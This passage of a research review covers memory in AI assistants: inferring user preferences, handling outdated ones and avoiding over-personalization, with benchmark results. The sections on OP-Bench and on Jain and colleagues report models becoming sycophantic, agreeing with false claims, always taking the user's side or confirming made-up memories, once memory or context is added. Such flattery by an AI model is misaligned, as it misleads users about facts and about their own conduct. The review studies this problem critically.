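The final guess is sensible, but the early statements are poor. One search for films rated 6 is hardly evidence that someone accepts modest options, and the second statement is too vague to guide anything. The memory became useful only in the third session, when the record contained two cheap choices of different kinds. The claim about interaction style has no support, since choosing a one-star hotel has nothing to do with how someone likes to talk to software. The memory also has no scope, so an agent would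 probably apply it even to a trip the user's employer was paying for.

The check accounts for most of PREFINE's advantage, even though it looks weak here. Yoon and colleagues scored each tool call with F1, a measure out of 100 that falls when the agent fills in wrong settings or leaves out required ones. On requests that specified none of the settings, three models averaged 29.7 when they read the full history, 21.5 with unchecked statements, and 57.9 with the check. When a model revised each statement five times without checking it, the average was only 13.4, so repeated revision without evidence made the memory worse. In a manual review, the final statement matched at least one of the user's intended preferences in 380 of the 459 histories and contradicted them in the other 79.

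### Storing evidence and scope

PREFINE's single statement takes up only about 26 tokens, which leaves no room to record where a preference came from or when it applies. Lu, Guo and colleagues (2026) add these details in *HabitusMem*. Their system writes each conclusion about the user as a record with four fields. For the developer who didn't want tests for her throwaway script, a record could look like this:

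*The user does not want tests | evidence: her remark while writing the script | scope: throwaway scripts | status: active*

The status can also show that a later preference has replaced this one, or that the user asked the assistant to stop using it. Lu and colleagues call these records beliefs because they state what the history implies about the user instead of repeating what the user said. In one of their examples, a user who has repeatedly rejected Penfolds wine asks for a bottle without naming a brand. When a system passes on fragments, such as old purchases and a bad review, the agent orders the wrong wine or none. HabitusMem infers that the user likes mid-priced reds and rejects Penfolds, and the agent orders accordingly.

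HabitusMem saves the raw history but not the beliefs it draws from it. For each new request, a small language model rereads the history and writes only the beliefs that matter for that request. A mistaken belief therefore doesn't stay in memory as a fact, though the model could make the same mistake again. The model's input is also limited, so it may not receive all the evidence in a long history. The paper describes belief in terms of probability, but the beliefs the model writes contain no probabilities. The model learned to write these beliefs from examples that nobody had checked for factual accuracy.

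*QUMem* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) deals with scope differently. A programmer might say in one conversation that she prefers concise code and that the current project must work with Python 3.9. The preference may be useful in any project, but the requirement applies only to this one, so a memory that combines them will be partly wrong for other projects. QUMem divides the history into episodes wherever the subject changes. From each episode it extracts facts (such as that the user joined a swimming club), preferences (that she likes supportive classes) and insights (that she tends to choose low-pressure exercise). Each note links to the messages it came from.

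When a request arrives, QUMem works out what it needs to know about the user, plans searches of the three stores, and combines the results into a description of the user's current situation. On PersonaMem, a multiple-choice test based on long conversations, GPT-4o-mini answered 61.0% of questions correctly with QUMem, compared with 53.0% for the best of three other memory systems. Removing the final search-and-combine stage reduced QUMem's accuracy to 54.5%, the largest loss from removing any one part. Wang and colleagues didn't test a model that simply read the full history, so their results don't show whether QUMem does better than that.

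Results were much lower on KnowU-Bench, where agents have to carry out personalized tasks on a phone. QUMem completed 17.4% of tasks and the best alternative completed 12.8%. These percentages are consistent with a set of 86 tasks, which would make the difference only four tasks.

### Full history, fragments, summaries and inferred preferences

Lu and colleagues made a broader comparison using two tests. The version of PersonaMem-v2 they ran has 5,000 questions about simulated users. VitaBench 2.0 has 771 tasks for 56 users, in which an agent orders deliveries, arranges purchases in shops and books travel. The users' preferences are implicit in their past conversations and records of their behavior. The agent tries each task four times, and a small language model plays the user and scores the results.

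The table combines these results with those of Yoon and colleagues on requests that omitted every setting. Mem0 and A-MEM are widely used memory systems. Mem0 extracts facts from conversations and updates them, while A-MEM keeps notes and links related ones.

| What the agent received | Tool calls, average F1 of five models | PersonaMem-v2, Qwen agent | VitaBench 2.0 reward, Qwen agent | VitaBench 2.0 reward, DeepSeek agent |
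|---|---|---|---|---|
| No history | not tested | 45% | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| Full history | 35 | 57% | 0.34 | 0.31 |
| Retrieved messages | 26 | 46% | 0.29 | 0.23 |
| A summary | not tested | 48% | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| Mem0's facts | 31 | 47% | 0.28 | 0.26 |
| A-MEM's notes | 44 | 49% | 0.30 | 0.32 |
| Inferred preferences (PREFINE in the first column, HabitusMem in the others) | 61 | 54% | 0.33 | 0.36 |
| A correct profile of the user | not tested | not tested | 0.33 | 0.38 |

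Retrieving past messages ranked last or near last among the ways of using history in all four columns, probably because similarity search tends to miss preferences the request doesn't mention.

Inferred preferences helped most when the agent had to apply them to something new. In the test cases where the needed value appeared nowhere in the history, PREFINE scored 32, compared with 18 for the full history and less than 18 for every other memory system. Even with PREFINE, the agent got most of these settings wrong. Some of the gap between PREFINE and the full history may come from the prompts, since Yoon and colleagues used one prompt for all the memory systems and a different one for the full-history agent.

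Giving the model the full history is a strong alternative when it fits in the model's input. This approach did best on the multiple-choice questions with both agents, though partly because the answer options seem to have revealed the preference. When Qwen had to write its own answer, the full history lowered its score from 0.256 to 0.227, while HabitusMem raised it to 0.326. A long history can also interfere with a model's use of what it already knows. On general-knowledge questions, Qwen scored 64% with no history and 52% with the full history.

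With a summary, the Qwen agent was inconsistent, completing 61% of the VitaBench tasks in at least one of four attempts but only 7% in all four. The figures for HabitusMem were 56% and 13%. Lu and colleagues suggest that an agent with a summary has to work out the user's choice again on each attempt, whereas a written conclusion settles it. Even an agent given a correct profile of the user's preferences earned a reward of only 0.33 or 0.38, perhaps because the profile lacked details that a particular order needed, such as exact quantities.

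HabitusMem's lead needs some qualification because its model was trained on the PersonaMem-v2 training set, including the labelled preferences, which prepared it for one of the two tests. Training also didn't clearly help the Qwen agent on VitaBench, where the reward was 0.34 for an untrained version with access to the request and 0.33 for the finished system. With DeepSeek, training raised the reward from 0.29 to 0.36.

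The fields for evidence, scope and status had a smaller effect than one might hope. Lu and colleagues retrained the system to write plain bullet points instead. The full records beat the bullets by 1.3 and 1.9 percentage points on the multiple-choice questions. On VitaBench, the full records led to a higher average reward, but more tasks succeeded all four times with the bullets (17% against 13% with Qwen). The records would still make it much easier for a person to find out why an agent believes something.

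### How people want to be helped

Most of these tests concern what the user wants to get, such as a cheap flight or a particular wine. People also have preferences about the help itself. Some want an assistant to ask before it sends a message, others find the question annoying, and someone who wanted one line may get five paragraphs. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether memory helps with preferences of this kind in *Why Bother Me Again?*

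The experiment used four simulated users, each with 14 kinds of preference, such as tone, length, how much the assistant does unasked, and how it requests missing information. Each preference had separate settings for work and personal life, making 28 settings per user. Over 99 sessions covering four simulated months, the assistant used 83 tools to handle the user's messages, files and plans. In 94 sessions, the user reacted live to the assistant's actions. The other five followed a script in which a preference changed.

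The users never named a setting. A user who wanted fewer unrequested messages would object to a reminder, but wouldn't say "set outreach to low". At one point in each live session, the assistant had to choose a setting. The researchers later tested all 28 choices in short new sessions, where the assistant could learn about the past only from its memory.

| Memory | Correct settings, average of four models |
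|---|---|
| None | 49.6% |
| Retrieved messages | 49.9% |
| Mem0 | 50.0% |
| MemOS | 50.0% |
| A text file that the assistant reads in full | 59.2% |
| None, but told the correct setting | 99.0% |

Random choice would have scored 45.2%. After months of reactions, the three retrieval-based systems did no better than an assistant with no memory. Li and colleagues contrast this with an earlier benchmark, in which assistants with Mem0, MemOS or retrieval answered most questions about content preferences correctly.

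To find out why, the researchers had two AI readers examine what the assistant saw just before it chose. With the retrieval systems, a preference that applied to the choice was present in only 7 of 334 cases. The assistant usually saw what had happened in earlier sessions instead, such as who was involved and which task was done. With the text file, a relevant preference was present in 60 of 111 cases.

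In one case the researchers traced, the user had objected to a reminder that the assistant sent unprompted. All four memory systems had stored the objection. When a similar decision came up, simple retrieval found the old reminder but not the objection. Mem0 and MemOS also returned descriptions of events. With all three, the assistant chose to contact the user often, which she had complained about. With the text file, the assistant received the objection and chose correctly. A second case had the same cause. Two cases are too few to tell how often this happens, but they show that saving a preference is of little use if the search covers only the subject of the current task.

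The text file differed from the other systems in two ways. A language model condensed old conversations into it, and the assistant read all of it instead of a few search results. The experiment doesn't test these differences separately, so the advantage could come from either. Averaged over the four models, the benefit was about 20 percentage points for one user, 10 for another, and less than 5 for the remaining two.

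An assistant can also know a preference and fail to act on it. When told the right setting, the assistants nearly always selected it, but their replies didn't always match. One assistant chose to hide its reasoning and then added a section headed "Why that day:" with three reasons. For the five hardest settings, which included short replies and hidden reasoning, only 60% of replies followed the setting well after the assistant had chosen it correctly, compared with 95% for the other settings. The assistants kept writing too much and asking too little, which are common habits of language models that a better memory wouldn't fix.

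### Users who were written before they were tested

Nearly all of this evidence comes from users whose preferences the researchers fixed in advance, because scoring an inference requires knowing the right answer. Fixing them also makes the task cleaner than it would be with real people.

Yoon and colleagues created many of their users by combining separate conversations from existing collections. One collection doesn't identify its speakers, so the researchers grouped sessions whose choices expressed the same preference and treated them as one person's. Conflicting choices were also always in the minority, so the agents were never tested on someone who spends little on hotels, spends freely on restaurants and is undecided about flights.

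The users in *Why Bother Me Again?* are more detailed. Li and colleagues based them on characters from two American television comedies, took their preferences from the scripts, and filled in the rest themselves. They changed names and places so that a model couldn't guess the preferences by recognizing the character. This seems to have worked, since the accuracy of a model's guesses fell from 53.2% to 46.4%, close to chance. But four comedy characters are a small and probably exaggerated sample of how people like to be treated.

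Preferences may also be easier to recover from a simulated user than from a person's edits, because the model playing the user could share habits of expression with the model inferring the preferences. GPT-4 wrote CIPHER's drafts, edited them as the user and explained the edits. In the HabitusMem experiments, the model that wrote the memories was a trained version of the one that played the VitaBench users and graded the results.

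Gao and colleagues also ran small tests with people. Seven volunteers compared 15 pairs of summaries, and in 11 pairs the majority preferred CIPHER's summary to the one based on raw edits. Three others edited outputs by hand, changing an average of 211 tokens in CIPHER's outputs and 98 in outputs based on the true preferences. But even these three followed preferences that the researchers had given them, so the test shows that people can carry out such edits but not that CIPHER can learn what a person privately wants.

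Real users also give fainter signals than simulated ones. Two annotators checked a sample of the simulated reactions in *Why Bother Me Again?* and found that 99.3% conveyed the intended preference. A busy person may say nothing, or fix the problem later in another program. CIPHER treats a draft that comes back with almost no edits as a sign that its description of the user's preferences was right, and stores that description again. It would do so even if the shop's developer accepted a clumsy email only because she had a meeting in two minutes.

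## Experiments on outdated preferences

Most of the simulated users in the previous experiments kept the same preferences. Real people's preferences change, and they rarely tell an assistant to delete what it saved. Someone might say in spring that she likes cycling to work in Seattle, then ask in autumn how to set up the electricity in her new flat in Portland. She hasn't retracted what she said about cycling, but an assistant that plans her commute from the old memory will plan a ride in Seattle.

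*STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) defines an implicit conflict as one in which a later message, combined with general knowledge, makes an earlier belief about the user untrue without an explicit correction. It distinguishes two types. In the first, both messages concern the same thing, such as the user's city. In the second, a change in one thing undermines a belief about another, as when a move to a new city disrupts a commuting habit.

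An implied change is only one way for a preference to lapse, and an assistant should treat each way differently:

| Kind of change | What the user says later | What should happen to "likes cycling to work" |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit correction | "I've stopped cycling, I take the train now" | replace it |
| Implied change | "How do I set up electricity in my new Portland flat?" | stop relying on it until she confirms it |
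| Temporary exception | "I broke my leg playing basketball" | suspend it until the leg heals |
| Return | "The cast is off and I'm back on the bike" | restore it |

The broken leg is Chao and colleagues' own example of the second type of conflict. They date each question to a time when the new circumstances still apply, so they never ask about the bike after the leg has healed.

### 400 implicit conflicts

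*STALE* contains 400 cases, 200 of each type, on about 100 everyday topics. Language models wrote the pairs of conflicting messages, and researchers reviewed every case. Each pair sits in a history of 50 conversations, about 150,000 tokens long, in which the other conversations have nothing to do with the conflict. The test asks three questions about each case:

- a direct question, such as whether the user still commutes by bike
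- a question with a false premise, such as a request for a maintenance plan "since the user rides a bike every day"
- an ordinary request, such as one for this week's commuting plan

An AI judge marked the answers. It agreed with human markers on 96% of a sample of 240 answers, and most of its mistakes were good answers it rejected. In each pair of figures in the table, the first is for conflicts about the same thing and the second is for conflicts between linked things.

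| System | Direct question | False premise | Ordinary request | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92%, 69% | 30%, 14% | 71%, 55% | 55.2% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76%, 42% | 4%, 3.5% | 39%, 23% | 31.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 35%, 9% | 2%, 2% | 29%, 17% | 15.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 30%, 9.5% | 0%, 0% | 11%, 1.5% | 8.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini with LightMem | 52.5%, 21.5% | 1%, 0.5% | 23.5%, 7.5% | 17.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini with Mem0 | 17%, 3.5% | 1%, 0% | 22%, 6.5% | 8.3% |
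| GPT-4o-mini with A-MEM | 13.5%, 8% | 0%, 0% | 7.5%, 1.5% | 5.1% |

Five other models scored between 3% and 22% overall, and two other memory systems, Zep and LiCoMemory, scored 6% and 8%. Of the existing memory systems, only LightMem clearly improved on the plain model.

When asked directly, Gemini usually answered that the old belief no longer held, but it often went along with a question that assumed it did. This failure is less worrying because the false-premise questions come from a third party who talks about "the user". A real user knows whether she still cycles, so if she asked for help with her daily ride, the request would be good evidence that she does. The ordinary requests are a better guide to how an assistant would serve her.

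### Why similarity search favors the old memory

A question about commuting is much more similar to a note about cycling to work than to a note about a broken leg. Chao and colleagues measured how this affects search results in LightMem. The old memory ranked first for 88% of direct questions and 85% of false-premise questions, both of which mention the old situation. For ordinary requests, which mention neither situation, the old memory ranked first 26% of the time and the new one 20%.

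The new memory was usually in the top 20 results, but even when it was, 79% of the answers to ordinary requests were wrong. In one case, a user had moved from Seattle to Austin, and the assistant said so when asked directly. But when the question was about neighborhood resources in Seattle, the old memory ranked first, the best Austin memory ranked tenth, and the assistant gave advice about Seattle.

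*When Retrieval Is Not Enough* (2026) makes the same distinction between finding the newest fact and using it. An old preference can also affect an answer that is otherwise right. In an example from *MemSyco-Bench* (2026), a user asks for resources on Indian classical music, and the agent recommends suitable ones but ties them to the user's former interest in Pacific Island rhythms.

### How CUPMem decides that a memory has expired

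When the new memory arrived, LightMem's search found the old one in 60.5% of cases, but LightMem marked only 3.3% of those old memories as needing an update. CUPMem, the prototype that Chao and colleagues propose, does most of its processing when a new memory arrives.

After each conversation, a model extracts statements about the user's present circumstances and sorts them under ten headings, such as health, location and transport. CUPMem then looks for old memories that the new statements might affect. It searches the headings those statements are under, other headings that a model predicts the change could affect, and, to a limited extent, the rest of the store. A broken leg belongs under health, but the prediction should lead the search to transport, where the note about cycling is.

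A model then chooses one of four verdicts for each old memory: keep, stale, replace or unknown. "Unknown" covers cases like the move to Portland, where the assistant can tell that the old route is useless but not how the user travels now. CUPMem stores stale memories as history. To answer a question, it checks the question's assumptions against these verdicts and bases the answer only on memories that are still current.

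With CUPMem, GPT-4o-mini's overall score rose from 8.7% to 68.0%. For the two types of conflict, it correctly answered 91% and 89% of the direct questions, and 78% and 75% of those with false premises. It handled only 32% and 43% of ordinary requests correctly, and these were the task closest to real use. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a much stronger model, did better on those requests without a memory system. CUPMem also cost about $0.37 per case, against $0.02 for LightMem.

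### Following a change down a chain

CUPMem has to infer which memories a change might affect. In *PACMI*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) instead store links from each memory to what it was based on. When a memory becomes outdated, the software can follow the links to everything that depended on it.

Suppose a user who lived in Sydney tells her assistant that she has moved to San Francisco. The store might contain these records:

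| Record | Based on | State after the move | Adjustment to search score |
|---|---|---|---|
| She lives in Sydney | her own statement | superseded | −0.22 |
| She commutes by ferry | living in Sydney | needs verification | +0.04 |
| Advice to rent near the ferry terminal | commuting by ferry | historical only | −0.10 |
| She likes quiet restaurants | her own statement | active | +0.12 |

A model compares the new message with the stored records and classifies it as an update to the Sydney record. The software marks that record as superseded and follows its link to the ferry commute, which needs verification because the user may also commute by ferry in San Francisco. The next link leads to the housing advice, which is now only of historical interest. The restaurant preference has no link to Sydney, so it stays active. These adjustments apply to questions about the present. If the user asks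 where she used to live, the software favors the superseded and historical records instead.

Wang and colleagues tested this on 100 cases with three questions each: one about the present, one about the past and one containing a false premise. PACMI answered 297 of the 300 questions correctly, and the best alternative, a version of A-MEM, answered 271. But the links contributed little to this lead. When the researchers stopped PACMI from following them, errors rose from 3 to 11, though the difference was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.057). A separate check for outdated assumptions in the question mattered far more. Without it, PACMI got 50 of the 100 false-premise questions wrong instead of 3.

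The test was also too easy to show how much the links help. Each case had only six old memories, and the model could see five entries at a time, so it nearly always saw the new information anyway. The researchers supplied the links, and every case had the same chain of three records. Real software would have to work out the links from conversations, and its errors could spread down the chain.

### Preferences that change with a user's life

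*STALE* and *PACMI* mix preferences with plain facts, such as where someone lives. *HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) tests only preferences. One of its simulated users likes Socratic discussion. After becoming a chief executive, she wants direct frameworks instead, but she mentions only the new job.

The benchmark has 4,245 multiple-choice questions about 360 such users, each with six months of conversation. The best of 25 models scored 52.8%. When a preference had changed, one of the four wrong options usually matched the old preference. Every model chose that option more often than it would have if its errors were spread evenly, but the option still made up only 29% of wrong answers, against an expected 25%. Accuracy was only 2.7 percentage points lower for changed preferences than for unchanged ones, so most of the difficulty lay in identifying any preference from such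 a long history.

GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon did no better on 200 questions when they read only the relevant conversations instead of the full history, scoring 27% and 58%. Adding one sentence in which the user stated the change in preference raised those scores by 22 and 11 points. People could often infer the change without that sentence. At least two members of a three-person panel chose the intended new preference in 87% of the 60 cases they saw, although they had the advantage of knowing the old one.

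Searching the history made results worse, because a conversation about a promotion, for example, doesn't mention discussion styles. A standard keyword search found the conversation about the life event for 18.5% of questions, while a random selection of the same size would have found it for 22.1%.

### Overwriting, dating, expiry, keeping both and asking

The simplest remedy is to overwrite the old memory, but this destroys information that the user may want later. In the *PACMI* experiment, a system that rewrote memories in place answered only 42% of questions about the past, while most other systems answered all of them. Repeated rewriting can also damage correct memories. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) finds that small errors accumulate because each rewrite starts from the last one, and that agents did better when they could only add notes. The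 system in *AtomMem* (2026) is more cautious and rewrites a fact only when new information logically contradicts it. This protects good memories but could easily miss the broken leg, which doesn't contradict a liking for bikes.

Dates let software use the newest statement, which is enough when a user explicitly corrects a preference. They are less useful when the newest statement about a topic, such as cycling, is itself outdated. They can also fail when a user returns to an earlier preference. In *When Should LLM Agents Forget?*, Vinayaka (2026) describes a date-based program that treats a repeated statement as a duplicate. If a user likes cycling, switches to the train and then goes back to cycling, the program merges her last statement with her first and concludes that she takes the train. Mem0 also did poorly on such cases in Vinayaka's tests, getting 24% right in a very small sample.

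An expiry date works for a temporary exception if the user says how long the exception will last. Lasting preferences seldom come with an end date, and the earlier survival calculation depends heavily on a rate that nobody knows.

Software can also keep both versions, with or without labels showing which is current. Vinayaka compared these options on questions about invented users, deliberately making more and more of the labels wrong. The table gives the change in GPT-4o-mini's accuracy, in percentage points, compared with keeping everything unlabelled.

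| Labels that were correct | Outdated memories removed | Everything kept, with labels |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | +18.1 | +15.7 |
| 83% | +7.4 | +5.4 |
| 74% | +1.5 | −2.0 |
| 61% | −9.8 | −11.8 |

Keeping a memory under a wrong label did about as much harm as removing it, because the model relied on the label. Labels are therefore worth having only if they are mostly right. Vinayaka recommends keeping all memories, without labels, until a developer has tested the labels on similar data.

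None of these experiments let the assistant ask the user. CUPMem's "unknown" and PACMI's "needs verification" would be natural points to ask a question, but both systems continue without asking. The extra sentence in *HorizonBench* gives some idea of how much an answer might help, since it is roughly what a user would say if the assistant asked whether her new job had changed how she likes to discuss things.

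### When a passing remark erases a lasting preference

A traveller whose profile says "always an aisle seat" might ask for a window seat on one flight because she wants to see the Alps. If the software takes this as a lasting change of preference, she'll get window seats from then on. The more readily a system treats old memories as outdated, the more often it will make this mistake.

*STALE* can't detect whether a system wrongly doubts memories that are still valid, because all 400 of its cases contain a real change. A system passes a direct question if it recognizes that the old information may no longer be valid, so one that treated every memory as possibly outdated would get full marks on those questions. CUPMem's high scores on them therefore don't show that it can tell a real change from a passing remark. Wang and colleagues acknowledge a similar gap in their test, where every record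 linked to an outdated one is affected.

*HorizonBench* comes closer, since 41% of its questions concern preferences that stayed the same. A system that abandoned preferences too readily would lose marks on those questions, but the published scores don't separate such mistakes from other errors.

Vinayaka measured the effect of erasing the wrong memories. With 20% of the relevant labels wrong, removing outdated memories still improved Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy by 18.0 points if the errors left outdated memories in place, but by only 4.7 points if they removed current ones. With 40% wrong, accuracy rose by 10.7 points in the first case and fell by 3.3 in the second. Vinayaka introduced these errors on purpose, so the experiment doesn't show how often a remark about the Alps would cause one.

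The mistake could be common, because most events in people's lives leave their preferences roughly unchanged. To make *HorizonBench* realistic, Li and colleagues followed 160 people for 13 weeks. Participants named six preferences that a planned event might affect and rated them before and after the event. Only 17.5% of 470 events were followed by a large shift in two to five of the six preferences, and some of those shifts may have been ordinary variation in how people answer questionnaires.

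Suppose a memory system catches 90% of real changes, about as many as CUPMem recognized when asked directly, and wrongly detects a change in 10% of the events that caused none. Out of 100 events, it would correctly act on about 16 and wrongly act on about 8, so about a third of its updates would be mistakes. The 10% is a guess, because nobody has published the figure for CUPMem. CUPMem and PACMI archive old memories instead of deleting them, so the traveller could restore her preference for aisle seats once she noticed the mistake.

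## Experiments on preferences applied where they do not belong

A preference can be current and still be irrelevant to the task. The developer's wish for no tests, for example, concerned only throwaway scripts. Even an agent that remembers this wish correctly has to recognize from the request and its circumstances that it doesn't apply to the orders page.

### Questions that need no memory

*OP-Bench* (Hu, Long et al., 2026) measures how often assistants bring personal details into answers that don't call for them. It has 1,700 questions built around 20 speakers from LoCoMo, an existing collection of long conversations. One speaker often talks about cooking and kitchen tools. When she asks about the difference between HTTP and HTTPS, a good answer leaves cooking out. Other questions deliberately sound related to her interests but aren't about them.

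The benchmark covers two other kinds of over-personalization. An assistant is repetitive if it gives nearly the same answer to different questions about one of the user's interests. It is sycophantic if it agrees with a false claim, always takes the user's side in a moral dilemma, or confirms a memory that the researchers made up. The table shows GPT-4o-mini's scores out of 100, where a higher score means less over-personalization.

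| Kind of question | No memory | Simple retrieval | Mem0 | MemU | MemOS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated to the user | 99.9 | 77.6 | 48.2 | 38.0 | 42.7 |
| Bait | 99.6 | 59.0 | 46.2 | 37.4 | 36.6 |
| Repetition | 71.9 | 63.3 | 56.0 | 54.0 | 54.7 |
| False facts | 81.0 | 38.6 | 44.4 | 37.8 | 39.2 |
| Moral dilemmas | 83.4 | 43.4 | 51.0 | 47.6 | 44.4 |
| Made-up memories | 68.5 | 26.8 | 22.2 | 22.3 | 23.4 |
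| Overall | 83.1 | 56.0 | 46.3 | 40.5 | 41.9 |

Across six models, adding memory lowered the overall score by between 26.2% and 61.1%. The first two rows exaggerate the problem a little, because an assistant that knows nothing about the user is unlikely to mention her cooking. Simple retrieval also cut the score for false facts by more than half, which is more worrying because a user's preferences have no bearing on whether a statement is true.

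The more elaborate memory systems generally did worse than simple retrieval, but good recall doesn't seem to be the cause. MemOS and Mem0 had similar *OP-Bench* scores, even though an AI judge gave MemOS 78% and Mem0 6% on LoCoMo's own questions about past conversations. A system can therefore be bad at recalling what the user said and still add personal details where they don't belong.

### Retrieval that never comes back empty

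Hu and colleagues trace the problem to two steps. When a question had nothing to do with the user, the memory systems still returned many entries, most of them only slightly similar to the question. The model then gave the memories too much weight. On average, each token of memory received more than twice as much attention as each token of the question. (Attention is the set of weights by which a model draws on different parts of its input as it writes.)

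A minimum similarity score might keep the cooking notes out of the HTTP answer, but it would let through the memories that MemU retrieved for the bait questions, which had an average similarity of about 80%. The evidence about attention is also only a correlation, so it doesn't show that the models would have answered better if they had attended less to the memories.

In *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?*, Feng, Gan and colleagues (2026) found a similar effect on the probabilities of individual words. When a user asked for a gift for a cat, an unrelated preference in the model's input made words such as "reunion" and "lively" more probable, and the suggestions shifted toward a party.

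### Ignore, support or dominate

An assistant should often follow a preference only partly, so Feng and colleagues use three grades of influence. In their example, a user who likes music with a strong rhythm asks for audio to help her sleep, and the assistant should ignore the preference. If she asked for new albums to try, the preference should support the answer, and the assistant should include some rhythmic albums among others. If she asked for more of her usual gym music, the preference should dominate, and the assistant should suggest only rhythmic music.

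The researchers tested models on 953 cases that people had checked, and instructed them to judge whether each preference applied. Some questions concerned a single preference, while others gave the model several to grade individually.

| Correct answers | Should ignore | Should support | Should dominate | Several preferences, all correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 86% | 100% | 98% | 73% |
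| DeepSeek-V3 | 38% | 78% | 82% | 6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 28% | 34% | 96% | 6% |
| GPT-5 | 12% | 58% | 82% | 2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6% | 84% | 24% | 6% |

The models were much worse than people at ignoring an irrelevant preference. In written answers, they rarely overlooked a preference that mattered. More often, they limited their suggestions to what the user already liked, or added personalized suggestions when general ones would have been enough.

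Feng and colleagues conclude that more capable models are worse at ignoring irrelevant preferences, but they tested only four models, too few to establish a trend. Although GPT-5 did worse than GPT-4.1, Qwen2.5-7B doesn't fit the trend, since it was by far the weakest model in the test and had the worst result.

### The same request in two situations

All of these models are at least a year old. *PairPref* (Lu, Wu and Zhang, 2026) tested newer ones with a more controlled design. Each of its 1,227 pairs keeps the preference and the request the same and changes only the situation, such as who else is present, how much time there is, or who the purchase is for. The preference should guide the answer in one situation but not the other, so an assistant that always or never follows preferences fails every pair.

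One pair concerns a user who will drink coffee only if it is single-origin and poured by hand. She is at a market stall and asks what to order. Her wristband has plenty of credit in the first situation, but only enough for the self-serve urn in the second. When Claude Opus 5 had to choose among four replies, it picked the hand-poured coffee in the first situation and the house drip in the second. But when it wrote its own answer to the second, it began "Skip the urn" and suggested that she wait and buy coffee at another shop.

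The models very often applied preferences where they did not belong. The middle columns of the table show how frequently they chose a reply that followed the preference, and the last two columns cover answers they wrote themselves.

| Model | Both choices right | Followed it when it fit | Followed it when it didn't | Both written answers right | Used it in both written answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
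| Claude Opus 5 | 66.4% | 76.4% | 11.5% | 9.3% | 88.7% |
| Kimi K3 | 59.5% | 76.0% | 18.3% | 10.6% | 83.6% |
| GLM-5.3 | 58.4% | 75.1% | 18.4% | 5.7% | 90.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 57.9% | 71.2% | 14.7% | 17.9% | 71.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 57.9% | 78.9% | 22.9% | 18.3% | 75.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 55.2% | 76.4% | 23.0% | 13.5% | 81.3% |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 54.1% | 71.6% | 20.3% | 12.7% | 81.2% |
| Grok 4.6 | 23.6% | 75.1% | 57.4% | 3.6% | 92.0% |

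Choosing and writing are scored by different rules, so the two success rates aren't directly comparable. But even on pairs where a model had chosen correctly both times, it used the preference in both written answers in 71.8% to 92.2% of cases. The researchers suggest that the list of replies helps by showing the model that it can set the preference aside. In ordinary use, an assistant has no such list, so the written answers are a better guide to how it will behave.

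The memory clearly caused much of this. Without it, the models' written answers matched the preference far less often in either situation. Shortening the list from 16 memories to five didn't reliably help, and four of the five models tested chose the unsuitable reply slightly more often with the shorter list.

Written answers were scored strictly, though. An AI judge failed any answer it found to rely on the preference, even implicitly, in the wrong situation. The researchers also excluded answers that covered both possibilities, such as recommending one thing if the user is alone and another if she has company. Two people who checked 200 pairs agreed almost perfectly about when the preference applied, but they saw revised versions of the situations, so their agreement doesn't directly validate the pairs given to the models.

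### Details that are accurate but unwelcome

A personal detail can also be relevant but inappropriate for an assistant to mention. *PersonaMem-v3* (Jiang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) includes tests of this in a benchmark built from over a million anonymized social media events. Each simulated user combines the histories of about ten similar people to protect privacy. The researchers then invented the rest of each user's digital life, including chatbot conversations, a calendar and sensitive events such as a miscarriage or a job loss.

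The restraint tasks cover three failures. An assistant can return to the same interest until the user tires of it, reveal something private in the wrong setting, or personalize an answer that doesn't need it. For example, a hotel recommendation shouldn't mention that the user has been reading about facial cosmetic surgery. Revealing private information and announcing "I know you like X" count as outright failures, however useful the rest of the answer is.

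The benchmark also has tasks where personalization is wanted, so an assistant can't do well overall by ignoring its memory. The effect of memory systems on over-personalization depended on the model, and they sometimes reduced it, although Jiang and colleagues had expected them to make it worse. *OP-Bench* found that memory systems increased over-personalization with every model, perhaps because it compared them with having no memory. *PersonaMem-v3* usually compared them with an assistant that reads or searches the user's full history, which has just as many chances to over-personalize.

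### Personal context and agreement

If someone asks whether she was wrong to snap at a roommate, her past questions about statistics homework shouldn't change the answer. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) used real conversations to test whether such unrelated history affects a model's answers. For two weeks, 38 American college students used the researchers' chatbot, which ran on GPT 4.1 Mini, for whatever they would normally ask an AI, making an average of 90 requests each.

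The researchers then gave five models ten descriptions of everyday conflicts, adapted from posts on a Reddit forum whose members had judged each writer to be in the wrong. They counted an answer as overly agreeable if it didn't suggest the user had done anything wrong. Each model answered under three conditions: without context, with a student's full conversation history, and with a short memory profile drawn from that history.

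| Model | Overly agreeable without context | Change with conversation history | Change with memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 points | +33 points |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 points | +16 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 points | no significant change |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | no significant change | no significant change |

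Something other than the personal content of the conversations may have made the models agreeable. When the researchers used unrelated, machine-written conversations of the same length, agreement still rose by 15 points for Llama, 9 for Gemini and 5 for GPT 4.1 Mini. The memory profile also came with an instruction to personalize the answer, and Jain and colleagues suspect that this instruction had more effect than the profile. If so, developers might reduce the problem by rewording the prompt, without deleting any memories.

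The results differed for political explanations, where the students rated how closely each answer reflected their own views. Adding their history made no significant difference by itself, but the answers moved closer to a student's views when the model could infer those views accurately. The model needed some information about the user to slant an explanation toward her politics, although it could become more agreeable without any.

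### Whether people want their memories used

In all these tests except the political ratings, the researchers decided when personalization was appropriate. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), 87 people judged answers to their own past ChatGPT questions. Each question had two answers, only one of which drew on memories from the person's profile. The researchers had 821 judgments after removing unreliable responses.

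| How the model used memory | Preferred with memory | Preferred without | About the same |
|---|---|---|---|
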